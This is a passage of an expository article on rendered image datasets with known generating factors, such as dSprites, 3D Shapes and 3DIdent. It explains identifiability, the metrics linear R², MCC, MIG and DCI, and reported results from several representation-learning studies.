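# Rendered image datasets with known factors, such as 3DIdent, as tests of what learned representations recover

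## What it means to recover a known factor

A rendered image dataset with known factors is a set of computer-generated images stored with the numbers chosen to generate each one. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such dataset, 3DIdent, in which ten numbers set the position, rotation and colour of a teapot, the colour of the ground, and the position and colour of a spotlight. Researchers use these datasets to study representation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a neural network condenses raw data such as images into a short vector of numbers, usually without human labels. The vector is supposed to describe what is in the image, and researchers can check whether it does by comparing it with the stored numbers.

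The known numbers behind each image are its ground-truth factors, written z = (z₁, …, z_d). A renderer g, usually a piece of graphics software, turns the factors into an image x = g(z). An encoder f, the network under test, turns the image into a code f(x), a vector whose entries are the code dimensions. The experimenter trains the encoder on images alone and uses the factors only afterwards, to test it. The composition h = f∘g maps the factors to the code, so what the encoder has recovered is a property of h. For example, h may return the object's hue unchanged, mix it with the object's position, or lose it.

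Photographs cannot be used for this test because nobody has a list of the factors that produced them, and people would disagree about which variables belong on it and how many there are. Without z, we cannot examine h. Zimmermann and colleagues call the true factors of natural images "inaccessible" and give that as their reason for building 3DIdent.

Even when a code contains all the information about a scene's factors, it matters whether the code keeps them apart. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, give the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left while a nearby knife stays where it is. If one code dimension mixes the cup's position with the knife's, a correction meant for the cup can move the knife as well. Researchers call a code entangled when its individual dimensions mix several factors. Such a code may still predict the scene perfectly well, so the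 problem appears only when someone tries to read or change one factor at a time.

### Identifiability and the three permitted ambiguities

The theory behind these tests relies on identifiability, a concept from statistics. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the standard definition, which is that a model is identifiable when two different settings of its parameters can never produce the same distribution of data. The paper uses a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. The simulator draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2 both give heads about 84% of the time.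 Even after a million tosses, an observer could not tell which pair of values produced them.

In representation learning, the hidden quantities are the factors. A learning method has identifiability if every encoder that fully meets its training objective must recover the true factors, up to some stated class of harmless changes. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) defines an encoder f as identifying the factors up to a class of functions 𝒢 if f∘g = h for some h in 𝒢. The class 𝒢 is the permitted ambiguity, so a smaller 𝒢 gives a stronger guarantee. Three sizes of 𝒢 matter here. As an example, the two factors could be an object's hue z₁ and its horizontal position z₂.

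The code might reorder and rescale the factors, giving (−2z₂, 0.5z₁). Position (z₂) now comes first, with its sign flipped and its unit changed, and hue (z₁) comes second, also in a new unit. Each code dimension still follows exactly one factor. This is uncontroversial because the factors' order and units were arbitrary.

**Recovery up to any invertible linear map** allows a code such as (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂), where z₁ is hue and z₂ is position. Half the sum of the two entries recovers the hue and half their difference recovers the position, so no information is lost. But both dimensions are entangled, and increasing either one changes hue and position together.

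**Any invertible function.** The code might be (z₁, z₂ + z₁²). Subtracting the square of the first entry from the second recovers the position, so the code has again lost no information, though no linear formula can undo the change. This guarantee ensures little more than that scenes with different factors get different codes. It is more useful when it applies separately to groups of factors. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes this case, in which an arbitrary invertible function may mix the factors within each group but not across groups. An encoder could then mix an object's three coordinates with each other while keeping them separate from the lighting.

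Many theorems about nonlinear renderers fall between the tightest and the loosest of these. They allow each factor its own invertible distortion, as in (z₁³, tanh z₂), but no mixing across factors. Joshi and colleagues list this as one of the three standard classes, in place of the unrestricted invertible function. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that such distortions are hard to exclude because, with a nonlinear renderer, stretching a factor's scale monotonically is as undetectable as changing its unit is with a linear one.

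All of these guarantees rest on idealized assumptions. The theorems of Zimmermann and colleagues, for instance, assume infinitely many comparison images and a training objective that exactly matches how the data were generated. They concede that an exact match is unlikely on real data. A rendered dataset lets them violate such assumptions one at a time and measure how well a finite network still recovers the factors.

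### Why unlabelled images alone cannot settle the matter

Without labels, even unlimited images and computing power do not determine the factors. This is easiest to see with two factors that follow independent Gaussian (normal) distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating it about the origin leaves it unchanged.

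Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, flipping one of them, to get two new variables:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The rotated factors w are again independent Gaussians with variance 1. A second renderer g′ can convert w back into z and then apply g. Drawing w and rendering it with g′ produces exactly the same distribution of images as drawing z and rendering it with g, yet "factor 1" is an even blend of hue and position in w and only the hue in z. An encoder that returns w therefore fits the images exactly as well as one that returns z. Zheng and colleagues conclude more generally that no objective that evaluates a code only through its distribution can detect such a rotation.

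The problem is much older than neural networks. Statisticians met it in factor analysis, where the "renderer" is a matrix of weights, and Hyvärinen and colleagues describe how they solved it by assuming that the factors are not Gaussian. A sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the original factors are the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for these directions and recovers the factors up to order and scale.

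Independence no longer identifies the factors once the renderer can be any smooth invertible function, as is the case with images. The mathematician Darmois gave a construction that shows this in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen published a slightly more general version in 1999. For example, children's height depends on their age, so the two are not independent. But a child's height percentile among children of the same age is uniform between 0 and 1 at every age, so it is independent of age. Age and percentile together determine height, so they are a valid set of independent factors behind the data, whatever the "true" ones were. In symbols, with age as x₁ and height as x₂, the second factor is P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁), the share of cases with the same x₁ whose x₂ falls below the observed value. The construction could also have started from any smooth blend of x₁ and x₂. *Nonlinear ICA Using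 Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the result as absurd, because on independence alone any observed variable could be taken for one of the hidden components.

Choosing non-Gaussian factors does not remove this ambiguity. 3DIdent draws its factors uniformly from a box, but one can convert two uniform factors into Gaussian ones with the normal quantile function, rotate them by 45 degrees, and convert them back. The result is a new pair of independent uniform factors, each of which depends on both originals, and a suitably altered renderer would produce the same images from them.

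Methods with identifiability guarantees therefore need more than a collection of separate images. Many use positive pairs, which are two images that training treats as related and pulls together in the code. With a rendered dataset, a researcher can make such a pair by changing the factors slightly and taking the image that matches the new values. Contrastive losses, which Zimmermann and colleagues study, use these pairs and also push unrelated images apart. Other methods use time. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) relies on the way factors change between nearby video frames. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain informally that time helps because independent factors must be independent at every delay as well as at the same instant, which adds many constraints that mixtures of the factors would violate. Others use interventions, which are sets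 of data in which something has altered the behaviour of particular factors, as in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023).

An extra signal helps only if rotating the factors would change it. Zheng and colleagues describe a case where rotation leaves the signal unchanged. Each factor changes over time by z⁺ = ρz + √(1−ρ²)·η, where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Rotating z and z⁺ together does not change the statistics of the pair, so training on such pairs, with a constraint that keeps the code Gaussian, recovers the factors only up to a rotation. Their remedy uses a signal from the renderer. If hue and position affect different sets of pixels, a blend of the two affects every pixel in either set, so they search for the rotation under which each code dimension affects the fewest pixels.

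### Two scores: linear R² and MCC

Once training has ended, the experimenter opens the file of factors and measures how close h comes to one of the permitted ambiguities. The usual tool for the linear class is a linear probe, a regression from the code to the factors. For factor j it predicts ẑⱼ = aⱼ + Σₖ bⱼₖcₖ, where the cₖ are the code dimensions and a and b are fitted constants. The score is the share of the factor's variance that the probe predicts:

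R²ⱼ = 1 − Σ(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)² / Σ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)²

Both sums run over images, and z̄ⱼ is the factor's mean. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the mean. A poor probe can score below 0 on held-out images. Averaging R² over the d factors gives a single score. Since a regression can undo any invertible linear map, R² is the natural score for a theorem that guarantees recovery up to such a map. For the same reason, as Joshi and colleagues point out, it cannot distinguish a linearly mixed code from one that keeps every factor in its own dimension.

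The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, is stricter. It allows each factor one code dimension and no more:

MCC = (1/d) · max over π of Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, c_π(j))|

Here π is a matching that assigns a different code dimension to each factor. The experimenter computes the correlation of every factor with every code dimension, finds the matching with the largest total, and averages the absolute correlations along it. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) motivates the matching with the case of a code that contains two independent factors in swapped order. Comparing them position by position gives a correlation of 0, although the code has recovered both. Because the matching is chosen to give the largest total, chance correlations can inflate the score. *Learning Linear Causal Representations* guards against this by finding the matching on half of the samples and reporting the score on the other half.

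The type of correlation matters too. Zimmermann and colleagues use Pearson's coefficient on their synthetic data, while *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement* uses Spearman's, which compares ranks and so tolerates any monotonic distortion. If a code dimension is the cube of a Gaussian factor, Spearman's coefficient is 1, while Pearson's is 3/√15, about 0.77. Spearman's is therefore the right choice for testing a theorem that allows each factor its own monotonic distortion.

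For the rotated factors in the argument above, let z₁ and z₂ be independent with unit variance, and let the code be c₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and c₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Adding the two code dimensions and dividing by √2 gives z₁, and subtracting c₂ from c₁ and dividing by √2 gives z₂. A linear probe can therefore recover both factors exactly, so R² = 1. The covariance between each factor and each code dimension is ±1/√2, and since all four variables have unit variance, these are also the correlations. MCC averages their absolute values over matched pairs, so it is 1/√2, or about 0.71, under either matching.

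Rotating two uncorrelated factors of equal variance by an angle θ gives a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) equal to the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ|. The MCC is lowest, at about 0.71, when the rotation blends the two factors evenly, so a score of 0.71 does not mean that the code has recovered 71% of anything. The minimum is lower with more factors, and blending four evenly gives 0.5.

The table puts three codes side by side, for independent Gaussian factors with unit variance and with Pearson correlations in the MCC.

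| Code | Change to the factors | Linear R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2z₂, 0.5z₁) | reordering and rescaling | 1 | 1 |
| ((z₁+z₂)/√2, (z₁−z₂)/√2) | invertible linear map | 1 | 0.71 |
| (z₁, z₂ + z₁²) | invertible function | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The code in the bottom row has lost no information, yet the linear probe recovers only a third of the variance of z₂, which lowers the average to 0.67. A probe that can fit curves, such as kernel ridge regression, would recover all the variance. The same code also scores higher than the rotated one on MCC, because one of its two dimensions happens to be clean. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing which ambiguity the theorem permitted. MCC has further weaknesses when the factors are correlated or the samples are few.

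The gap between the two scores also appears outside toy examples. In one 3DIdent run, Zimmermann and colleagues trained an encoder on positive pairs that differed by Gaussian steps, with no bounds on the code, and it reached an R² of 96.43% but an MCC of 54.94%. When the same combination produced low MCC on their synthetic data, they attributed this to rotational symmetry, since rotating the factors did not change the training objective.

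### Two reference scores

How good a score of 96% is depends on how hard the task was. Zimmermann and colleagues report two reference scores alongside their results.

One baseline for a recovery score is the score of the raw input with no encoder. "Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process" calls this the identity model, and fits the same regression directly to the observations to check that the problem needs a nonlinear solution. In a synthetic test with ten factors on a sphere and a small random network as the "renderer", the raw input already had an R² of 66.98%, so a trained encoder that scored 65% would have done worse than no encoder. On 3DIdent the raw images scored only 5.25%, so almost all of any score above that comes from the encoder. The baseline for MCC can also be well above zero. In another synthetic test, with ten factors in a box, the raw input scored 46.55%.

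The other reference is an encoder of the same kind trained on the true factors, by minimising the squared error between its output f(g(z)) and z. If this encoder also failed, a low score for the label-free method would be weak evidence against the method, since the network might be too small or the images might not determine the factors. On 3DIdent's held-out test images, the supervised encoder reached an R² of 98.67% and an MCC of 99.33%. Its R² on the training images was 99.98%, so most of the shortfall in test R² comes from generalising to new images.

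These figures help explain the puzzling run above. Its R² of 96.43% is about two points below the supervised score, but its MCC of 54.94% is more than forty points below. The same kind of network can put each factor in its own dimension when it is trained on the true factor values, so the shortfall in MCC must come mainly from what the training signal left undetermined.

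## The first testbeds: dSprites and 3D Shapes

Two datasets from DeepMind preceded 3DIdent, and researchers still use both. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) consists of black-and-white images of a single flat shape, or sprite. Its makers describe it as a "unit test", the programmer's term for a small check that one component does its job. Burgess and Kim (2018), in *3D Shapes Dataset*, released colour images of a solid object standing in a room. Both datasets use images of 64 by 64 pixels, and their factors take these values:

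| dSprites factor | Values | 3D Shapes factor | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| shape | 3 (square, ellipse, heart) | floor hue | 10 |
| scale | 6, from 0.5 to 1 | wall hue | 10 |
| orientation | 40, over a full turn | object hue | 10 |
| horizontal position | 32 | scale | 8 |
| vertical position | 32 | shape | 4 |
| | | orientation | 15, from −30° to 30° |

dSprites contains 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images, and 3D Shapes contains 10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 480,000. Each dataset has exactly one image for every combination of factor values. The images are stored in a fixed order, so an image's index determines its factors. In dSprites, vertical position changes fastest, so the same sprite one horizontal step away is 32 images later, and the next orientation is 1,024 images later.

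### What a complete grid allows and what it leaves out

With a complete grid, a researcher can vary one factor while holding the others fixed. For example, one can encode 32 dSprites images that differ only in horizontal position and plot each code dimension against that position. If the code separates the factors, only one dimension changes.

Some early scores depended on this property. One by Higgins and colleagues, as described in Eastwood and Williams's *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (2018), uses pairs of images that share one factor while the others vary at random. It averages the absolute differences between the paired images' codes, and a linear classifier must then identify the shared factor. This is easy if one code dimension hardly differs within the pairs. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), which used 3D Shapes, proposed a similar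 but simpler score. According to the paper, this score needs samples with one factor held fixed, which a dataset may not supply unless it covers all combinations, and it does not suit factors that depend on one another.

The grid has no values between its steps, so dSprites has no scale between its third and fourth, while the theorems described earlier treat factors as continuous. The factors are also independent. Each combination appears once, so the floor's hue in 3D Shapes does not help predict the wall's. Factors in the world are often related, as age and height are, and a researcher would have to discard or repeat images to imitate that. The grid also has no values beyond its range, such as a camera angle over 30 degrees. A finer or larger grid quickly becomes impractical, since ten factors with ten values each would need ten billion images.

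dSprites has a further flaw. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly within the Same Domain*, point out that a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its orientation is not a function of the image. No encoder can recover a number that the image does not determine. When they restricted orientation to less than a quarter turn, most models went from an R² of about 70–95% on randomly chosen test images to nearly 100%.

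### MIG

Shape is awkward for the R² and MCC scores because its stored numbers are only labels. Renumbering the four objects in 3D Shapes changes the correlation between shape and a code dimension, although the code itself stays the same. Mutual information avoids this problem. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it depends only on how often their values occur together:

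I(v; c) = Σ p(v, c) log₂ [p(v, c) / (p(v) p(c))]

*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) uses this quantity to define the mutual information gap, or MIG. The calculation runs as follows.

1. Sort the values of each code dimension into bins. Zheng and colleagues, for example, use twenty bins of equal width.
2. Compute the mutual information between every factor and every code dimension.
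3. For each factor, subtract the second-highest value from the highest.
4. Divide this gap by the factor's entropy H(v), the total uncertainty about it, and average over the factors.

For K factors, with c₍₁₎ and c₍₂₎ the two dimensions most informative about factor vₖ, this gives

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(vₖ; c₍₁₎) − I(vₖ; c₍₂₎)] / H(vₖ)

Suppose two independent factors, v₁ and v₂, are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the code is (v₁, v₂), one dimension carries the full 1 bit about each factor and the other carries none, so MIG is 1. If the code is instead (v₁ + v₂, v₁ − v₂), the sum determines v₁ when it equals 0 or 2. Half the time it equals 1 and gives no information about v₁, so it carries half a bit about v₁, as does the difference. The same is true for v₂, so the gap is zero for both factors and MIG is 0, although a linear probe recovers both factors exactly.

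MIG can also be high for a code that does not separate the factors. Suppose the first dimension is 2v₁ + v₂ and the second is constant. The first dimension determines both factors because it takes a different value for each of their four combinations. The gap for each factor is therefore 1 bit and MIG is 1, even though the only useful dimension mixes the two factors.

### DCI

Eastwood and Williams avoid this by scoring the two directions separately. Disentanglement measures whether each code dimension captures only one factor, and completeness measures whether each factor is captured by only one dimension. A third criterion, informativeness, measures how well a probe predicts the factors. The framework is called DCI, after the initials of the three criteria.

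The procedure first fits one probe per factor to predict that factor from the whole code. The probe for factor j must also give the importance Rᵢⱼ of each code dimension i. Eastwood and Williams use two kinds of probe. The first is a lasso regression, a linear probe with a penalty that drives weak weights to zero, and a dimension's importance is the absolute value of its weight. The second is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a dimension's importance is the share of the trees' splits that use it.

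To score disentanglement, turn each row of R into proportions and measure how spread out they are:

Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

The sum in the second line is the row's negative entropy, with logarithms to base K, the number of factors. Dᵢ is 1 if the dimension matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is the average of Dᵢ weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance, so unused dimensions hardly count. Completeness is computed with the same formula on the columns of R, with the number of code dimensions as the logarithm base.

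With two factors, a dimension whose importance splits 90% to 10% between them scores only 0.53 out of 1 for disentanglement. With tree-based probes, the code that put 2v₁ + v₂ in one dimension scores 1 for completeness and 0 for disentanglement. A single "DCI" figure in a paper is usually the disentanglement score.

The choice of probe changes the scores. Eastwood and Williams tested the framework on 200,000 rendered images of a teapot, with continuous angles and colours instead of a grid. For the code of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds the image from it, disentanglement was 0.67 with the lasso and 0.86 with the random forest. For the code of InfoGAN, another generative model, it was 0.75 and 0.91. Switching from the lasso to the random forest therefore reduced InfoGAN's lead over the VAE from 0.08 to 0.05. Eastwood and Williams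 also warn that if the factors have a rotationally symmetric distribution, informativeness remains valid but disentanglement and completeness depend on an arbitrary rotation.

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) connects the framework to linear and nonlinear identifiability and adds two measures, one for the size of the code and one for how powerful a probe must be to use it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies the framework's entropy formulas to the features that interpretability methods extract.

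### Twelve thousand models

By 2018 researchers had proposed many methods, mostly variants of the VAE, that they claimed could disentangle factors from unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) compared six of them under equal conditions in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A VAE is trained to minimise the error in rebuilding the image plus a penalty that keeps the code close to independent Gaussian noise. β-VAE multiplies that penalty by a constant β. The other methods modify the penalty differently, for example by directly penalising statistical dependence between code dimensions.

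Locatello and colleagues trained six methods, all with the same network and a ten-dimensional code, on seven datasets, including dSprites, 3D Shapes and three versions of dSprites with random colours or backgrounds. For each method and dataset, they tried six regularization strengths (β or its equivalent), each with 50 random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and other random elements of training. This produced 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 models, which they scored on six measures, including MIG and DCI disentanglement.

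They then measured how well the way a model was trained predicted its score. On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance in scores, and method and regularization strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41%, about as much as the choice of method, and a good seed with a poor setting often beat a bad seed with a good setting. The exact split depends on the regularization strengths they tried, and they note that some methods might have done better with other values.

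Such variation would matter less if researchers could identify the good runs, but MIG and DCI require the true factors, which unlabelled photographs lack. Locatello and colleagues found no clear relation between disentanglement scores and measures that need no labels, such as the error in reconstructing images. They also tried choosing the best setting on one dataset and using it on another. When the dataset and measure stayed the same and only the seed changed, the chosen setting matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% with a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the measure also changed.

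A VAE's encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each code dimension, and training draws a random sample from them. Another problem was that most of the penalties act on the sample, while researchers usually take the mean as the code. As the penalty grew stronger, the dimensions of the sample became less correlated, but for most methods the dimensions of the mean became more correlated.

Locatello and colleagues also proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the models and the data, which extends the rotation argument to any independent factors with a density. They concluded that researchers cannot reliably identify good models without labels, and that future work should state what supervision or assumptions it relies on. They found no reliable sign that higher scores let a later classifier learn from fewer examples, but they treat this result with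 caution because few of their models were well disentangled. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures sometimes differ on what counts as disentangled.

### Holding out part of the grid

All these scores come from test images drawn from the same grid as the training images. A network could do well by memorising how each region of the grid looks, without learning how a factor changes an image. Schott and colleagues tested for this by training on about 30% of the grid and testing on the rest, using four different splits.

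The random split drew training images from anywhere in the grid. The interpolation split removed scattered values from training, such as the third and eighth of the ten hues in 3D Shapes, so that every missing value had training values on both sides. The extrapolation split removed one end of each range. On dSprites it removed the two largest scales, the last eight orientations and the last seven positions along each axis, which left 4/6 × 32/40 × 25/32 × 25/32, or 33%, of the images for training. In the composition split, every value appeared in training, but many combinations appeared only in the test.

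They trained more than 2,000 models of 17 kinds. Some learned from images alone or from pairs of images, and a small network then learned to predict the factors from the frozen code. Others trained directly on the true factors. The table gives the mean R² on test images, in percent, for three of the 17 kinds. SlowVAE, the method from *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement*, learns from pairs of images. The convolutional network trained on the true factors. The dSprites rows use the version with orientation limited to a quarter turn.

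| Dataset and model | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, β-VAE | 94.3 | 4.3 | 94.8 | 29.5 |
| dSprites, SlowVAE | 99.8 | 58.9 | 99.5 | 77.1 |
| dSprites, convolutional network | 100.0 | 53.3 | 99.7 | 78.4 |
| 3D Shapes, β-VAE | 99.9 | 99.6 | 90.8 | 34.4 |
| 3D Shapes, SlowVAE | 99.8 | 97.2 | 87.4 | 32.8 |
| 3D Shapes, convolutional network | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 48.9 |

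Models handled values between those seen in training fairly well, but did much worse on values outside that range. On 3D Shapes, every kind of model scored at least 97% on the random split, but the best extrapolation score was 67.8%. Even the convolutional network, which was trained on the true factors, extrapolated poorly. Models handled new combinations of factor values well on 3D Shapes but poorly on dSprites. Schott and colleagues suggest that this is because the floor, wall and object in 3D Shapes stay in roughly the same places, so a network can read each colour from a fixed patch of pixels. If so, a high composition score on 3D Shapes is weak evidence that a model has learned to separate factors in general. Scores dropped even more on MPI3D, a dataset of real objects on a robotic arm.

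When one factor lay outside the training range, the models predicted a value closer to the training average, usually one within that range. They predicted the other factors about as well as before. For example, a model shown a heart larger than any in training would tend to underestimate its size but predict its position correctly.

Schott and colleagues also tested the small network that reads out the factors. Given the true factors, or the true factors with their signs flipped, it scored at least 99% on every split, so it did not cause the failures. An encoder that recovered the factors up to order and sign, both inside and outside the training range, would therefore have passed the test. Identifiability theorems guarantee recovery only on the training distribution, so SlowVAE's failure to extrapolate does not contradict its theory.

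### DSReg on 3D Shapes

Researchers still use the grids but now sample from them differently. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested DSReg, their method for removing an unknown rotation from a code, on 3D Shapes. They first needed pairs of related images, which the dataset does not provide.

They drew six independent standard Gaussian numbers, one per factor. For the second scene in the pair, they applied the Gaussian update described earlier with ρ = 0.95, which turns each number z into a slightly different z⁺. They converted each number to its percentile under the normal curve, took the grid value at that percentile and looked up the stored image with those six values. For example, z = 0.5 lies at the 69th percentile and selects the seventh of ten equally likely hues. The difference between z and z⁺ has a standard deviation of about 0.32, a little more than one hue step near the middle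 of the range.

This procedure gives the static grid a kind of motion, but the grid's limits remain. It orders the four shapes, which have no natural order, because small changes in z switch between shapes with neighbouring numbers. The image also reveals the shape but not the exact Gaussian value that determined it, and the shape accounts for at most 86% of that value's variance.

The encoder was trained on these pairs with LeJEPA, an objective that gives the two images of a pair similar codes and keeps the code close to Gaussian. This leaves the rotation of the code unknown. DSReg then looks for the rotation without changing the encoder. At each of a set of anchor images, it takes the nearest neighbours in the code and fits a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, that predicts differences in the image from differences in the code. The resulting matrix B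 estimates how much each image feature changes when each code dimension changes. DSReg chooses the rotation R that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of BRᵀ, averaged over the anchors.

Suppose hue affects only pixel A and size affects only pixel B, each with slope 1. The matrix of slopes for the unmixed factors has two 1s and two 0s, which total 2. After a rotation of 45 degrees, all four entries are ±0.71 and their absolute values total 2.83, so the search selects the unmixed code. The theorem behind the method requires that no two factors affect exactly the same set of pixels, because rotating two such factors would not change which pixels each one affects. It allows one set to contain another, as when lighting affects the whole picture and an object's colour only part of it.

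Zheng and colleagues compared four methods over twenty runs each. β-TCVAE is a VAE variant with an added penalty on dependence between code dimensions.

| Method | MCC | Linear R² | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.272 | 0.191 | 0.318 | 0.080 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.277 | 0.199 | 0.345 | 0.102 |
| LeJEPA | 0.640 | 0.861 | 0.298 | 0.069 |
| DSReg | 0.921 | 0.861 | 0.901 | 0.419 |

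LeJEPA and DSReg have the same linear R² because their codes differ only by a rotation. The other three scores rise sharply when the rotation aligns the code with the factors. MIG stays much lower than MCC even for DSReg, partly because MIG divides mutual information by the factor's entropy. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.92 share about 1.4 bits, while a factor with ten equally likely values has an entropy of 3.3 bits. By this rough calculation, even a code with no leakage would have a MIG of about 0.4.

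The comparison is less even with the VAEs, which trained on single images rather than pairs. Zheng and colleagues also fixed β at 4 without tuning it, although Locatello and colleagues had shown how much that setting matters. The VAEs lost less information about the factors than their low linear R² suggests, since boosted decision trees predicted them from the β-VAE code with an R² of 0.738.

On dSprites, with orientation again limited to a quarter turn, Zheng and colleagues did tune the VAEs over five values of β, and DSReg still had the higher MCC. But the encoder's linear R² was only about 0.53, and no rotation can improve that. In ten further runs on each dataset, they compared DSReg with an earlier sparsity criterion applied to the same matrices. DSReg's MCC was clearly higher on 3D Shapes (0.92 against 0.76), but on dSprites the difference (0.60 against 0.57) was well within the variation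 between runs.

Much of the gap to the VAEs on 3D Shapes comes from the factors that change few pixels. Every method captured the three hues, which colour large areas of the image, to some degree. On scale, shape and orientation, which change few pixels, the VAEs' scores collapsed, while DSReg recovered all three. Zheng and colleagues attribute the VAEs' low scores to reconstruction. A VAE is trained to rebuild the image, so a factor that changes a thousand pixels counts for far more than one that changes fifty. DSReg's criterion depends on which features a factor affects, and LeJEPA never rebuilds the image.

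LeJEPA and the pairs it trains on must account for part of the result, since a rotation can only separate information that the code already contains. All six factors change at the same rate in those pairs, so the training signal does not favour the hues. The experiment does not show how a VAE trained on the same pairs would encode scale, shape and orientation.

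## 3DIdent: one teapot and ten continuous factors

Zheng and colleagues had to round every factor to a grid value to make pairs of related scenes from 3D Shapes. Zimmermann and colleagues had built 3DIdent five years earlier, partly to avoid such grids. They drew each scene's factors at random from continuous ranges, as the theorems about continuous factors require. They also wanted images with some features of natural scenes, such as shadows, changing light and an object that rotates about all three axes, whereas the object in 3D Shapes rotates about only one.

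### The scene and its ranges

Each image shows a teapot above a plain coloured ground, under a coloured spotlight. Zimmermann and colleagues rendered the scenes with Blender, a free 3D graphics program, using code adapted from CLEVR, an earlier dataset of simple solids for testing visual reasoning. The images measure 224 by 224 pixels, the size at which researchers usually test image classifiers. Ten numbers describe each scene:

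| Factor | Numbers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| position of the teapot along three axes | 3 | −3 to 3 |
| rotation of the teapot (three Euler angles, or successive turns about three axes) | 3 | −π/2 to π/2 |
| position of the spotlight on a half-circle above the scene | 1 | −π/2 to π/2 |
| hue of the teapot | 1 | −π/2 to π/2 |
| hue of the ground | 1 | −π/2 to π/2 |
| hue of the spotlight | 1 | −π/2 to π/2 |

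Each of the ten factors is a uniform random draw between 0 and 1, which is then scaled to the factor's range. Before scaling, every factor has the same variance, and a step of 0.1 is a tenth of the range for any position, angle or hue. The published dataset, *3DIdent* (2021), contains 250,000 training images and 25,000 test images, each with its factors. The test scenes are separate random draws, so an encoder cannot score well on them by memorising the training images. Rendering took about 150 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

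### Making the renderer invertible

The identifiability theorems assume that different factors always produce different images, but rendered images can easily violate this assumption. A plain ball looks the same in every orientation, and a square in dSprites looks the same after a quarter turn. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore chose the Utah teapot, a standard test model in computer graphics since 1975, whose spout and handle make its orientation visible. They also gave the teapot, spotlight and ground different colour saturations (1.0, 0.8 and 0.6), because a teapot with the same hue as the ground could otherwise blend into it, hiding the teapot's position and rotation.

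Hue is circular, running from red through green and blue back to red, which creates another difficulty. If a factor covered the whole circle, its lowest and highest values would give the same colour, and nobody could tell them apart from the image. In 3DIdent the hues run from −π/2 to π/2. If these are angles with red at zero, they cover half the circle, from violet through red to yellow-green, and the two ends have different colours. However, the paper gives no formula for converting the values into colours, and one that stretched the range over the whole circle would give both ends the same colour.

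The supervised encoder's R² of 98.67% on test images is indirect evidence that the hues do not wrap round. If they did, scenes just either side of the join would look almost identical but have hue values at opposite ends of the range, and a smooth network would make large errors there. Errors near a narrow join could still account for part of the remaining 1.33%.

Hue wraps around in a successor dataset, *3DIdentBox* (Bizeul, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2023). It has twelve sets of paired teapot images, with hues and rotation angles that run from −π to π, listed as 0° to 360° in the finished image. The two extreme values of a hue therefore give the same picture, although the paper describes the rendering as invertible. An encoder tested on these images has to place a sudden jump somewhere on the colour wheel or lose accuracy around the join.

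The training script that Zimmermann and colleagues released, *main_3dident.py*, supports both cases. By default it treats the rotations, hues and spotlight position as periodic and places them together on a sphere. These seven factors take eight coordinates, and the teapot's position brings the total to eleven. A separate switch treats all ten factors as dimensions of a box, which matches the paper's description of the data.

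The rotation angles can also be ambiguous. If they follow Blender's usual order, then when the middle angle is 90 degrees in either direction, the other two rotate the object about the same axis, and the image depends on those two angles only through their sum or difference. In 3DIdent this happens only at the edge of the range, so it does not violate the theorem's assumption inside the range. Near the edge, though, the image determines those two angles poorly.

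### The InfoNCE loss

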